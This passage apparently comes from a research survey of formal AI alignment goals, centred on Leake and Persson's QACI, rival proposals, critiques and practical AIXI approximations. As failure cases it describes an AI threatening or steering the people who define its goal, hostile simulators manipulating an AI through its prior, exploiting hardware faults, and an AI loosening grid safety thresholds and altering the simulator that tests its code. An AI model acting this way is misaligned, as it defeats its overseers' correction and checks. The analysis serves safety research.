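The file has to be long because a program can produce b without finding the real file, by reading any stretch of memory and flipping a fixed set of bits. The same method works for replacement files, so the conditions on f and g do not exclude it. But the program must contain the list of bits to flip, which is about as long as the file. The list adds almost no complexity for a three-bit file, but for a random file of several gigabytes it makes the program so complex that its weight is negligible next to that of a program that finds the real file.

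For each pair of programs, the search also keeps only the matching states with the highest weight in δ. Leake and Persson intend this to select the earliest matches, so that a later AI can't take over the search by filling its surroundings with copies of the file.

Two more files help identify the right universe and the right moment. The designers produce the first, μ₁, before the question file, and the second, μ₂, after it but before they launch the AI. Leake and Persson would include an explanation of the plan, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. The definition counts a location for the question only if μ₂ lies in that location's future more than the location lies in the future of μ₂, which places the question before the launch.

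### From the question to a score

Once the definition has located the question file q, it replaces q with the opening question q′ and considers how that altered world would develop. Suppose the user reads the question on a Monday, works for a week and writes an expression, π, that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1. The user then adds a signature:

Sign(π, q′) = ExpensiveHash(π followed by q′), followed by π

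ExpensiveHash turns any text into a long string that looks random. Without a signature, a short answer would appear by chance in many places, so a search would return whichever answer was easiest to find. The signature makes the answer file rare and ties the answer to this question.

The definition now searches the futures of the altered world for every possible signed answer. The weight of an answer π is the total weight of all the ways of locating it:

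QACI(q′)(π) = Σ(γᵣ) Loc(Sign(π, q′), Future(γ_q(q′)))(γᵣ)

Here γ_q replaces the question, so γ_q(q′) is the world in which the user reads q′. Future gives a weight to each state that could follow, and γᵣ ranges over locations for the answer. The result is a set of weighted answers, since the user might write different things in different futures. The definition treats each answer as mathematics and excludes any that do not produce a scoring rule.

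The final score of an action a combines all the scoring rules from all the hypotheses. If h stands for one universe together with one choice of the shared information ξ and one location for each of q, μ₁ and μ₂, the formula is:

Score(a) = Σ(h) W(h) × Σ(u) P(u | h) × u(a)

W(h) is the product of the weights of the universe, the shared information and the three locations. P(u | h) is the share of answers under h that produce the scoring rule u, and u(a) is a's score under that rule.

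Suppose only two hypotheses matter. The first locates the user's real question file, and the second locates something else whose "answers" are meaningless. The AI can take one of two actions, A or B.

| Location of the question | Weight | Scoring rule | Share of answers | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.03 | u₁ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Correct | 0.03 | u₂ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
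| Mistaken | 0.01 | u₃ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Score(A) = 0.03 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0256
Score(B) = 0.03 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0212

A wins, as the user would want. If both locations had a weight of 0.02, A would score 0.0184 and B 0.0248, and the meaningless answers would decide the outcome. With these numbers, the correct location needs almost twice the weight of the mistaken one. Leake hopes that harmless mislocations will act like noise and largely cancel out, but she sees a more serious danger in locations arranged by a hostile intelligence.

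Making the shares add up to 1 under each hypothesis keeps the correct hypothesis from losing weight just because the user did something complicated. A thoughtful answer that refers to many later weeks of work may be much harder to locate than a meaningless one.

Leake and Persson have not decided how to combine the scoring rules. The formula above takes a weighted average, but they also consider a bargaining method called Rose, which would limit how much threats to lower the other rules' scores could shift the result in one rule's favour.

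### Chaining the weeks

A week is too short to work out how a powerful AI should act, so the user may also return an expression that refers to another interval. The expression might amount to "put my notes into the question file and use the answer to that". In the next hypothetical week, the user starts with the same memories as before, reads the notes, makes some progress and passes on longer notes. A chain of 5,200 intervals contains a century of work, although no user experiences more than a week of it. The intervals exist only in the definition, so none of this work takes any real time.

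Leake sees this chain as a form of "long reflection", a period in which people work out what they value before taking irreversible decisions. She also sees it as one way to implement coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky's version draws on all of humanity, while QACI starts with one user, who would have to decide how to take everyone else into account.

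The chain could break if a user died during one of the weeks. Leake therefore suggests a branching network, in which several users work on the same question and later users compare their answers. If each of three users independently had a 10 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a thousand cases. The network protects against accidents but not errors of judgement, because all three users are the same person with the same blind spots.

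Each interval also needs the location of the question file. If each one had to search for it again with a 1 per cent chance of error, a chain of 100 intervals would avoid error only 37 per cent of the time. Leake and Persson avoid repeating the search by passing the question's original location to the expression that the user returns. Later intervals can then reuse it, although they still have to locate each answer.

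The user can also return a mathematical question that no real computer could answer, and the definition will insert the correct answer into a later question file. This gives the user something like an oracle. It is dangerous because a large enough computation could contain a hostile AI whose output the user then reads. Leake suggests that users could avoid large computations, or run them only after proving them safe.

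### Scoring actions instead of worlds

QACI scores actions, such as the text of a command for a computer to run, rather than histories of the world. The AI chooses one action from a finite set and then halts. The score comes from a fixed expression that takes no input from the AI, so nothing the AI does can change which action scores highest, and there is no reward signal for it to seize.

The AI might still affect the world other than through its chosen action, for instance by exploiting a hardware fault while it computes. The score does not discourage this, so Leake wants the AI isolated strictly enough that its chosen action is its only meaningful influence on the world.

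An earlier version of the idea, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, has the user consider one action at a time and return a number for it. The user might not know how to choose a meaningful number, so an alternative in the sketch is to present two actions and ask which is better. In the later formalisation, the user returns a rule that covers every action at once.

As in Christiano's proposal for scoring actions, the hypothetical users have to settle the difficult questions, including decision theory, during their reflection. If the best action is a command that launches a new AI, a good scoring rule has to distinguish safe AI designs from dangerous ones. The users must therefore solve the alignment problem, or find some action that avoids it, even though the people who wrote the goal could not. They would have far more time and a mathematical oracle, and it is not absurd to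 think that this would be enough. Leake's accounts describe no test of this assumption, even on a small scale with real people and shorter intervals.

### How complete the definition is

QACI comes much closer to passing Yudkowsky's test for a real definition than a phrase like "what people would want after ideal reflection", because it specifies who reflects, for how long, and how the result becomes a score. Leake and Persson believed they had filled in most of the critical details.

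The clearest gap is ExpensiveHash, because Leake and Persson list its requirements without supplying a function that meets them. People must be able to compute it, but the AI must not, even with methods that nobody has thought of yet. It must also require too much computation for the programs that search for files, or they could generate a signed answer instead of finding one in the world. Leake and Persson suggest using a function that needs a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary hardware. The combining method is also undecided, and someone still has to produce the files q, μ₁ and μ₂.

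Even with a complete version, the ideal optimiser would need an oracle, not just a very fast computer, because the formula for locating files uses only programs that halt on every input.

The 2023 formalisation is the most developed version of this mathematics found in a limited search, which turned up no later revisions. The 2024 essay *The formal goal is a pointer* defended the general approach, and a March 2026 copy of Leake's Alignment Forum profile shows no newer work on QACI, though later work may exist elsewhere.

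### Four other formal goals

Leake has listed four other candidates for a formal goal. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". Leake thought it might serve as a formal goal, though Kosoy did not design it for that purpose. June Ku developed metaethical AI, a researcher who writes as plex suggested the universal alignment test, and Leake herself proposed insulated goal-programs.

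| Proposal | What the AI would pursue | What the goal must define |
|---|---|---|
| PreDCA | The values of the person who launched it | Causation, agency, and which agent is the AI's "precursor" |
| Metaethical AI | What people's own standards for moral reasoning imply | How a brain's physical states amount to beliefs, desires and norms |
| Universal alignment test | Good behaviour, prompted by the hypothesis that it is in a simulation | A parent universe, control over resources, and a way to compare amounts of resources |
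| Insulated goal-programs | The running of a program that should come to contain desirable worlds | What it means to run a program forwards |

Under PreDCA, the AI searches the universe for an agent that caused it to exist, checks that this agent is the intended human, infers what that human values and helps achieve it. QACI borrows the ideas of describing the universe from outside and serving a person as they were before the AI's launch. Leake worried that PreDCA's search might select a nearby fly, or evolution, instead of the human. She preferred to search for strings of bits, because information theory offers some assurance that a long random string will not appear elsewhere.

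Ku tries to define ethics more directly, assuming unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the human brains in it. The first stage finds a decision algorithm that matches the causal structure of a brain, describes its behaviour compactly and makes the person out to be as reasonable as possible. The second stage assigns meaning to the parts of that algorithm, starting with sensations and building up to beliefs about their causes. The AI can then work out what follows from the standards people implicitly use when they reconsider their values.

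Ku argues that this is better than simulating a whole person, because a simulation reproduces the person's biases along with their moral reasoning. Centuries in a strange environment might also change someone beyond recognition. But Ku's approach depends on a correct theory of what moral judgements are and how brain states get their meaning, while Christiano's goal and QACI leave such questions to the person who reflects.

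It is also doubtful that a brain's structure determines what its owner wants. Two identical thermostats can have opposite effects on a room's temperature if one controls a heater and the other an air conditioner, so nobody can tell what a thermostat is for without looking at what it is connected to. Ku answers that the simplest mental states refer only to sensations, and that a brain comes to refer to external things by reasoning about what causes those sensations. This may work for beliefs about tables and chairs, but it is less clear that it works for values, which people partly acquire from their society.

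Insulated goal-programs require the fewest definitions, but only because the difficult part is writing the program itself, which must come to contain worlds worth living in. The goal also attaches no value to anyone outside the program.

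## Checking the goal against an unlimited optimiser

Nobody can run an unlimited optimiser, so people can only reason about what it would do with a formal goal. They look for a way the goal could lead to a bad action, check whether the definition allows it, and then repair the goal or explain why the problem doesn't arise. Critics have found several possible failures, some of which depend on mathematics and others on what people would decide after thinking for a long time.

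### Values left out of the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies goals that mention only some of the things people care about. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes. People prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A designer gives a robot a goal that rises with J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot changes the world step by step and eventually maximises the goal's score.

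If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the goal includes.

This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level might be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. Suppose that, for every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u to people form a closed and bounded set, so that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. Then pursuing any incomplete goal eventually brings the value down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is unbounded for some u, a robot could pursue at least one incomplete goal without this guaranteed loss.

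Suppose people value wealth, x, and free time, y, where x + y = 100 and the true value is ln x + ln y, but the goal counts only ln x.

| x | y | Goal's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3.00 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 60 | 40 | 4.09 | 7.78 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | about 0 |

As y approaches zero, the true value falls without limit, but the goal's score hardly changes. A weak optimiser that started at 20/80 and stopped at 60/40 would leave people better off, while the ideal optimiser would do the most harm. So good results from a weak system are poor evidence that its goal is safe to give to an unlimited one.

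The loss depends on the theorem's conditions. If y could not fall below 10, the true value would stop falling at 6.80. If the true value were simply x + y, there would be no loss, because each unit of wealth gained would make up for a lost unit of free time. The theorem applies when people become less willing to trade something away as they run out of it, which is plausible for most of what they care about.

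Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot could hold constant every attribute the goal omits, but this is difficult when nobody has a full list. Alternatively, people could keep revising the goal, which works in their model if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. The second remedy isn't available if the goal is fixed before launch.

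Christiano and Leake avoid listing attributes by leaving values to a person's reflection. The theorem would apply again if the person's final scoring rule left something out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises this objection to Christiano's proposal, arguing that optimising a reasonable approximation of the right goal can give a very different result from optimising the goal itself. However, the person could know about the theorem and write a rule that penalises drastic changes to anything they do not understand.

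How much would a designer have to tell an AI about human values to make a fixed goal safe? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derived a lower bound. They start from the observation that a robot acting at random will probably fall over, whereas a highly capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two cases. Avoiding catastrophe then requires at least this many bits of information about the designer's values:

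bits ≥ (1/p) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

- t is the lowest acceptable value, on a scale where 1 is the best.
- b is slightly more than the average value that results from pursuing an arbitrary goal.
- p measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The largest of these chances is p.

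If t = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the expression in square brackets is about 2.3, and the designer must supply at least 2.3 billion bits (roughly 290 megabytes), which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly greater, because describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and a safe goal would need millions or billions of fallbacks. The bound therefore depends heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

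The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows outcomes in the same group to share a value, but the groups are still independent. QACI assumes the opposite, that a fairly short definition can fix the score of everything by referring to one person's judgement. It also scores actions rather than outcomes, so the theorem does not formally apply to it, although this makes little difference if the person judges actions by their results. The theorem is therefore a better argument against writing out a list of values than against indirect normativity.

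This check also casts doubt on adding to a list of forbidden actions as problems appear. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an AI that has to reduce outages on a power grid loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that tests its code. Designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but there are too many others to exclude in advance.

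Restraining an optimiser can help even when its goal is poor. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, some goal leads to better results than acting blindly, however little information the designer can supply, as long as the optimiser is penalised enough for departing from harmless behaviour. They did not show how to find the right goal or penalty for a real system.

Researchers can look for values missing from a goal by strengthening the optimiser in a simulated world where they know the true score of each outcome, and noting when the goal's score diverges from the true one. This method can find a missing value only if someone thought to include that value in the simulation.

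### Influence on the people who define the goal

In 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, objected that the AI in Christiano's proposal might use the reflecting person's predictions about the AI to steer that person towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. He thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

An unlimited optimiser could use a threat to get the highest score without doing anything useful. Suppose the person specifying the goal can either define a demanding one or give the AI the highest possible score whatever it does. The AI adopts a policy of causing great harm unless the person chooses the second option. A person who accurately predicts this policy may give in, even though the two never communicate.

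Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the discussion, replied that the AI cannot control the process if the process takes no input from the AI and does not run a copy of it. He considered the ban on running a copy no different from the ordinary precaution against running any other dangerous AI during the reflection. The AI could still affect the final number through its actions in the world, but it could not affect the people who decide how that number depends on the world.

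Christiano expected the people inside to end this isolation once they were powerful enough, because that is how they would control the AI. The isolation therefore protects them only while they remain cautious.

Reading the definition is enough to check whether the AI's output is an input to the process. It is much harder to ensure that nobody inside the process predicts the AI. In QACI, the user can request large computations, which might include a simulation of the AI. An ideal optimiser that returns the highest-scoring action under a fixed rule cannot make threats, because it cannot choose another policy. An agent that must guess the rule has more freedom, and a user who predicted its guesses might respond to them.

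The user might also predict threats from agents other than the AI. In a later discussion of Christiano's proposal, Yudkowsky wrote that blackmail by distant agents is a problem for any AI that reasons through such predictions, and that nobody yet knew how to describe an AI that was immune. A small model of the user, the AI and a third agent could show whether following a proposed decision theory leads to giving in to threats. Resisting threats in the model would not guarantee that a human user would resist them.

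### Hostile hypotheses in the universal prior

Some programs in a universal prior simulate whole universes. In 2016 Christiano argued that some of these universes would contain civilisations with a reason to influence whoever uses the prior. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu explained the argument in more detail and added examples.

Suppose an AI uses the prior to predict what its camera will record next. The intended hypothesis has to specify the laws of physics and the camera's location. The location takes many bits, because nothing in the laws of physics singles out one camera. A rival hypothesis describes another simple universe, whose inhabitants have worked out that people elsewhere use universal priors to make important decisions. They arrange some part of their universe so that a short program reading it would reproduce the camera's record so far. Then, at a moment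 that matters to them, they change what the program reads to influence the AI's decision.

With some invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| | Intended hypothesis | Hostile hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Where to read the data | 150 bits | 20 bits |
| A 1 per cent chance that the inhabitants try | – | 7 bits |
| Which camera they imitate | – | 100 bits |
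| Total | 350 bits | 327 bits |

Here the hostile hypothesis has 2²³ (about 8.4 million) times the weight of the intended one. If it took 130 bits to say which camera the inhabitants imitate, the intended hypothesis would have 128 times the weight of the hostile one. Nobody knows the real figures, and small changes in them reverse the conclusion.

About five years later, Christiano retold the argument as a story in a discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. A critic objected that the inhabitants cannot know which part of their universe the program reads. In the critic's example, the program has 80 output instructions with three possible settings each, which gives about 10³⁸ combinations. Nothing the inhabitants observe would favour one combination over another, so they could do no better than guess at random, and the critic thought that sensible agents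 would not bother.

Christiano replied that the inhabitants do not have to choose one combination. They can ignore the many that produce nothing coherent and target many of the others at once, for example by building vast numbers of cameras, arranging star-sized clumps of matter or controlling extremely energetic events. An ordinary camera on Earth is also very awkward for a short program to read. He therefore thought that people trying to send a signal would have an enormous advantage over people who happened to build a camera. His reply answers the claim that the inhabitants are helpless, but it doesn't settle how many would want to try.

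A second objection is that Solomonoff's method is guaranteed to make only a limited total error in any computable world. Hostile hypotheses lose weight whenever they predict wrongly, so they cannot mislead the AI for ever. However, a hypothesis could predict correctly for decades and be wrong only once, when a single error would be disastrous. The guarantee also fails when the AI's predictions affect what happens next, as they do for any agent that acts on them.

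Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why he came to take the argument more seriously. Solomonoff's method does not assume that a computer inside the world is running it. Under the method's assumptions, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the fact that it comes from a robot is surprising and needs explaining. The hostile hypothesis explains it, because the inhabitants would choose to imitate the data of decision-makers. A person would not need this explanation, since anyone making predictions already knows that they are part of the world.

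Wyeth still thinks the prior is probably not hostile in practice. For it to be hostile, the other universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and provide a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants have to want to influence other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals attempting the same thing. The AI also has to work out what they want. The AI should become less concerned about them as it passes more important moments without interference, although this could take many years.

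Kosoy thinks the danger is more general and threatens any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, forms hypotheses directly about its own observations and can work out which civilisations are likely to exist. She thinks a reliable defence would have to remove the AI's special position as an observer outside the world. QACI partly does this by describing universes from outside, but its definition still has to locate the user's file, so it again needs extra information to specify one place.

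Leake's weights for time may also help an attacker, because they fall so slowly that a civilisation acting a thousand times later than ours loses only about 20 bits.

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) makes the argument without the universal prior. An AI that believes it is probably in a simulation may do what it thinks the simulators want, even if it reasons well by its own standards. In his example, the AI hands over a border planet to aliens because it thinks someone created the world to influence its decisions. A farmer on the planet asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail for that purpose. The AI and the farmer have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation, so a choice that is reasonable for the AI can be terrible for the farmer.

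The argument has gaps, but none of the objections refutes it, so a builder cannot assume that the prior is harmless. Researchers could compare the lengths of intended and hostile hypotheses in very small artificial universes. They could also try to prove a limit on the weight of hostile hypotheses under a particular prior. Such a proof would be more useful than another estimate of what distant civilisations might want.

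### The wrong file or the wrong counterfactual

The conditions that QACI places on the programs f and g do not guarantee that only the file changes. In the six-cell world 101100, replacing the file 110 in cells 3 to 5 with 001 should produce 100010. But suppose that f records whether cell 1 matches cell 3, rather than whether cell 1 is on. Both cells are on at first, so f records a match. Inserting 001 turns cell 3 off, and g then has to turn cell 1 off to preserve the match, which produces 000010.

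Applying f to this new world returns the file 001 and an unchanged remainder, as the definition requires, and the method works for all eight possible files. But the method has also changed a cell outside the file. If that cell were part of the user's brain, the person consulted under the definition would be slightly different from the user.

The weights for simplicity and shared history make large, elaborate changes unlikely to dominate. But in a universe like ours, there are far more ways to change the file along with something else than to change the file alone, and the definition's safety depends on the total weight of those additional changes.

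Copies of the question file cause a different problem. A laptop may store the file in its working memory, on its disk and in a backup. If the definition alters only the backup, the user reads the random original and writes no answer. Someone who opened the backup years later could still answer the question and sign the result, because people must be able to compute the signature. A powerful AI built after the user's week had ended might do the same.

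Leake and Persson's preference for the earliest matches should reduce this danger. Leake hopes that harmless errors will cancel out, which is reasonable only if they do not tend to favour the same action. Leake has also named two open problems, how to locate files reliably and how closely the prior must match our physics.

This failure is the easiest to investigate by experiment. Researchers could put a file in a small grid that follows the rules of the Game of Life, list all short pairs of programs that satisfy the conditions, and measure how much weight goes to the intended replacement. The test would take little effort and could expose a flaw in the definition, but a good result would give the definition only modest support, since the grid would contain no user, backups or intelligent attacker.

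### Reflection that goes wrong

Even if the definition identifies the right person and question, the person may reach a bad conclusion. In the comments on *The formal goal is a pointer*, Wei Dai asked about Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, and Mao Zedong. They may have had values that would have remained harmful after any amount of reflection, or they might have avoided disaster if they had been more intelligent or had thought for longer. QACI therefore needs both a suitable person and a way to prevent that person's mistakes.

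The essayist was 60 per cent confident that these two men, and almost everyone else, would arrive at nearly the same values if they were rational enough and had a good enough decision theory. If they would not, the choice of person would be a huge problem. The essayist was somewhat reassured that alignment researchers, the most likely candidates, tend to be altruistic. Dai replied that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before the disaster.

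He would not even want an AI to maximise the values he would hold after reflection. A person's values may depend on their circumstances, so someone who lives in a normal society should not necessarily trust who they would become if given control of the universe. He suggested that the young, idealistic Mao likewise should not have trusted his later self. This objection is especially relevant to QACI because its user reads a question implying that their answer may determine the future.

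Long reflection also gives errors time to accumulate. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each week that the user adopts a mistaken idea that is never corrected. The chance of avoiding every such mistake over a chain of 5,200 weeks is about half of one per cent. If later users notice most errors, the chain could improve steadily. The result depends mainly on whether people correct mistakes faster than they make them, and extra time alone does not ensure that.

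*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares possible goals to a landscape in which better goals are higher up. A person might climb a small hill and stop there, believing it was the highest. Or the best goal might draw people from every hill, in which case the starting point would matter little. The essay treats this second case as possible, but not certain enough to stake the future on.

Dai would prefer to point the AI at a social process that most people could justifiably trust. This would require a better understanding of how philosophical reasoning works and better rules for how groups discuss and settle questions. QACI could accommodate part of this idea because its definition searches for files, and a group could write the answer as easily as one person. But a committee in a room for a week is far from a process that most of humanity has reason to trust, and someone would still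 have to choose its members and rules.

Researchers could give several groups the same moral question, have each group pass notes through a long series of participants, and compare the conclusions. Very different conclusions would show that the choice of participants matters. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because people from similar backgrounds may make the same mistakes.

### Proof and judgement

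Once everyone accepts a mathematical model of what people value, someone could prove whether an unlimited optimiser would sacrifice a particular omitted value, but deciding whether the model includes everything important takes judgement. Similarly, a proof could show that the AI's output does not enter the reflection process, but not that the people inside it will resist a threat they imagine.

The location of the files is the most promising subject for a proof, because the definition fixes the weight of every location. A proof would still need assumptions about our physics and about what intelligent attackers could arrange. The weights of hostile hypotheses are fixed too, but nobody has a method for adding them up. Until someone proves a useful bound, confidence in the prior has to rest on rough estimates.

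Proving that a person's reflection will end well requires a mathematical definition of a good conclusion. If researchers had such a definition, they could use it as the goal and would not need the reflection.

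## Building an agent that runs on a real computer

Even if researchers had a formal goal that passed every check, they would still need an agent that could pursue it on a physical machine. Hutter suggested in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that practical AI programs should aim at AIXI as chess programs aim at perfect play. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats AIXI as the upper limit on a formal measure of intelligence.

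Researchers have tried to turn the ideal of an unlimited optimiser into a practical program by searching all short programs, replacing the parts of AIXI that need the most computation with ones that need less, looking for the best program for a given machine, and training neural networks.

### Searching all short programs

Hutter described a computable variant of AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). This variant later became known as AIXItl, after its limits on computing time, t, and program length, l.

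The simplest way to limit AIXI is to keep its equation but consider only worlds that a program of at most l bits can simulate in t steps. Hutter rejected this version because the agent would still search every sequence of actions and observations by brute force. In chess, it would do at least as well as any brute-force player with t steps per move, but such players play very badly.

AIXItl searches through possible agents instead. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action and an estimate, w, of the total reward it will get from then on. Since AIXItl takes the action that comes with the highest estimate, a bad program could win by outputting an enormous number. Hutter therefore admits a program only if there is a proof that, in every possible situation,

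w ≤ V

where V is the program's expected future reward under AIXI's universal prior. The agent then works as follows:

1. It writes out every string of a fixed length and keeps those that prove this condition for some program.
2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for at most t steps, and counts the estimate as 0 if the program has not finished.
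4. It takes the action with the highest estimate, receives the next observation and reward, and returns to step 3.

Nobody can compute V exactly, but a program can compute a lower bound on it. The program can search for worlds that fit the evidence, add up the weighted rewards from those it finds, and stop after a set time. If rewards are never negative, the remaining worlds cannot lower the total. With more time, such bounds get arbitrarily close to the best achievable value.

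Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The cost per decision is up to about 2^l × t steps. With l = 100, t = one million and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, this comes to:

2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁶ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁶ steps
1.27 × 10³⁶ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 1.27 × 10¹⁸ seconds ≈ 40 billion years

That is almost three times the age of the universe, for programs no longer than a dozen characters of text. Each extra bit of program length doubles the time. The agent doesn't run programs without proofs, which lowers the figure, but finding the proofs takes even more computation. Checking every string of 1,000 bits would take roughly 10³⁰⁷ steps, although the agent has to do this only once.

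AIXItl keeps AIXI's prior, so it still depends on the reference machine, and it never acts on an inflated estimate. But its optimality concerns estimates rather than rewards. AIXItl ignores any program that acts very well but cannot prove it.

Valid estimates can even lead the agent to abandon a good plan. Suppose program A has a plan worth 10 and proves this today. Tomorrow the rest of the plan is still worth 10, but A proves only that it is worth at least 1. Program B proves that its own plan is worth at least 2, its true value. AIXItl switches to B and gets 2. Hutter noted the related difficulty that each program must be able to continue what another has started. A chess player who takes over someone else's attack may not know how to finish it.

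Hutter thought AIXItl could run, at best, in toy environments, and that removing the factor of 2^l without losing generality would almost certainly be very difficult. He found a construction that removes it, but it adds an even larger fixed amount of computation.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes another design that relies on proofs. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program and rewrites its own code when it proves that the change would be useful according to a given score. It can act while it searches for proofs, but if it never finds a useful one, it keeps running its original program.

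### Replacing the expensive parts of AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version of AIXI that could run on an ordinary computer. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces both AIXI's universal prior and its exhaustive planning.

The agent considers only worlds in which the next bit of input depends on a limited number of recent bits, whereas AIXI considers all computable worlds. In one such world, a 1 might be followed by another 1 nine times out of ten, while the chances after a 0 depend on the bit before it. These rules form a tree. There are 26 possible trees that use at most three recent bits and 458,330 that use at most five, and the experiments allowed the agent to use between 32 and 96. A method called context tree weighting averages the predictions of all the trees without listing them, and gives simpler trees more weight. The agent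 therefore keeps AIXI's preference for simplicity, but it can't represent most of the worlds AIXI considers.

To plan, the agent samples possible futures from what it has learned. It spends more samples on actions that have done well so far, while still trying the others. As the number of samples grows, its estimates converge on the result of a full search of the learned model. In noughts and crosses, the agent chooses among nine actions and could see any of 19,683 board patterns after each one. A naive search nine steps ahead would have to consider about 10⁴⁷ sequences, but the agent played almost perfectly with 2,500 samples per move.

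Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems. It learned each one from experience, without being told the rules, and came close to the best possible score on all of them.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per decision | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze with no view of the agent's position | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
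| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid with no view of the agent's position | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Each problem has its own reward scale. In the poker game, for example, the theoretical maximum average reward is 1/18, or about 0.056.

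In the tiger problem, an agent loses 100 points if it opens the door with a tiger behind it and earns 10 if it opens the door with gold behind it. Listening loses one point and gives the tiger's correct location 85 per cent of the time. After the agent has listened once, opening the apparently safe door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. If a second report agrees with the first, the door is safe with a probability of about 0.97 and opening it is worth about 6.7 points. The agent therefore has to gather information before acting.

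In the extended version, the agent must listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door. A simpler planner with the same learned model and number of simulations scored −0.97, while the full agent scored 3.97. The simpler planner did almost as well as the full agent on most of the other problems, which Veness and colleagues attributed to those problems needing little planning.

The agent also played a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, receiving only a few bits of information about nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors.

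These were good results for a general learning agent at the time, but the approximation loses much of what makes AIXI ideal. AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up to get it. MC-AIXI-CTW looked only two to twelve steps ahead, so it missed any benefit that came later. Veness and colleagues compensated by having it take random actions during training, very often at first and less often later. Random exploration is harmless in a small game but dangerous in a world where one mistake could be permanent.

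Their theoretical argument for the agent's long-run performance does not cover such worlds. They assumed that the agent can recover from any mistake, and that the rules depend on a limited history and never change. They acknowledged that even with these assumptions the argument was not completely rigorous. They also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

Later researchers widened the range of worlds that such agents can represent. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng let the agent describe its situation with logical formulas instead of only recent bits, and tested it on controlling an epidemic in a network of contacts. They still regarded a good practical approximation of AIXI as an open problem. Their agent chose its formulas at the start and kept them. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for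 AIXI Agents* (2023) removed this restriction by letting new knowledge enter while the agent runs.

### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI's planning takes a lot of computation partly because it works out the best action for every later cycle. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes Self-AIXI, an agent that optimises only its present action. It learns to predict what it will do later, combines this prediction with its beliefs about the world to estimate the value of each action it could take now, and picks the best.

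Suppose the agent can go right for a reward of 4, or left to a box that contains a reward of 10. AIXI would go left, because it would open the box when it got there. If Self-AIXI predicts only a 30 per cent chance that it would open the box, it values going left at 3 and goes right. A few visits to the box could correct the prediction, and the agent would prefer to go left once the predicted chance rose above 40 per cent. But an agent that always goes right may never find out what it would do at the box.

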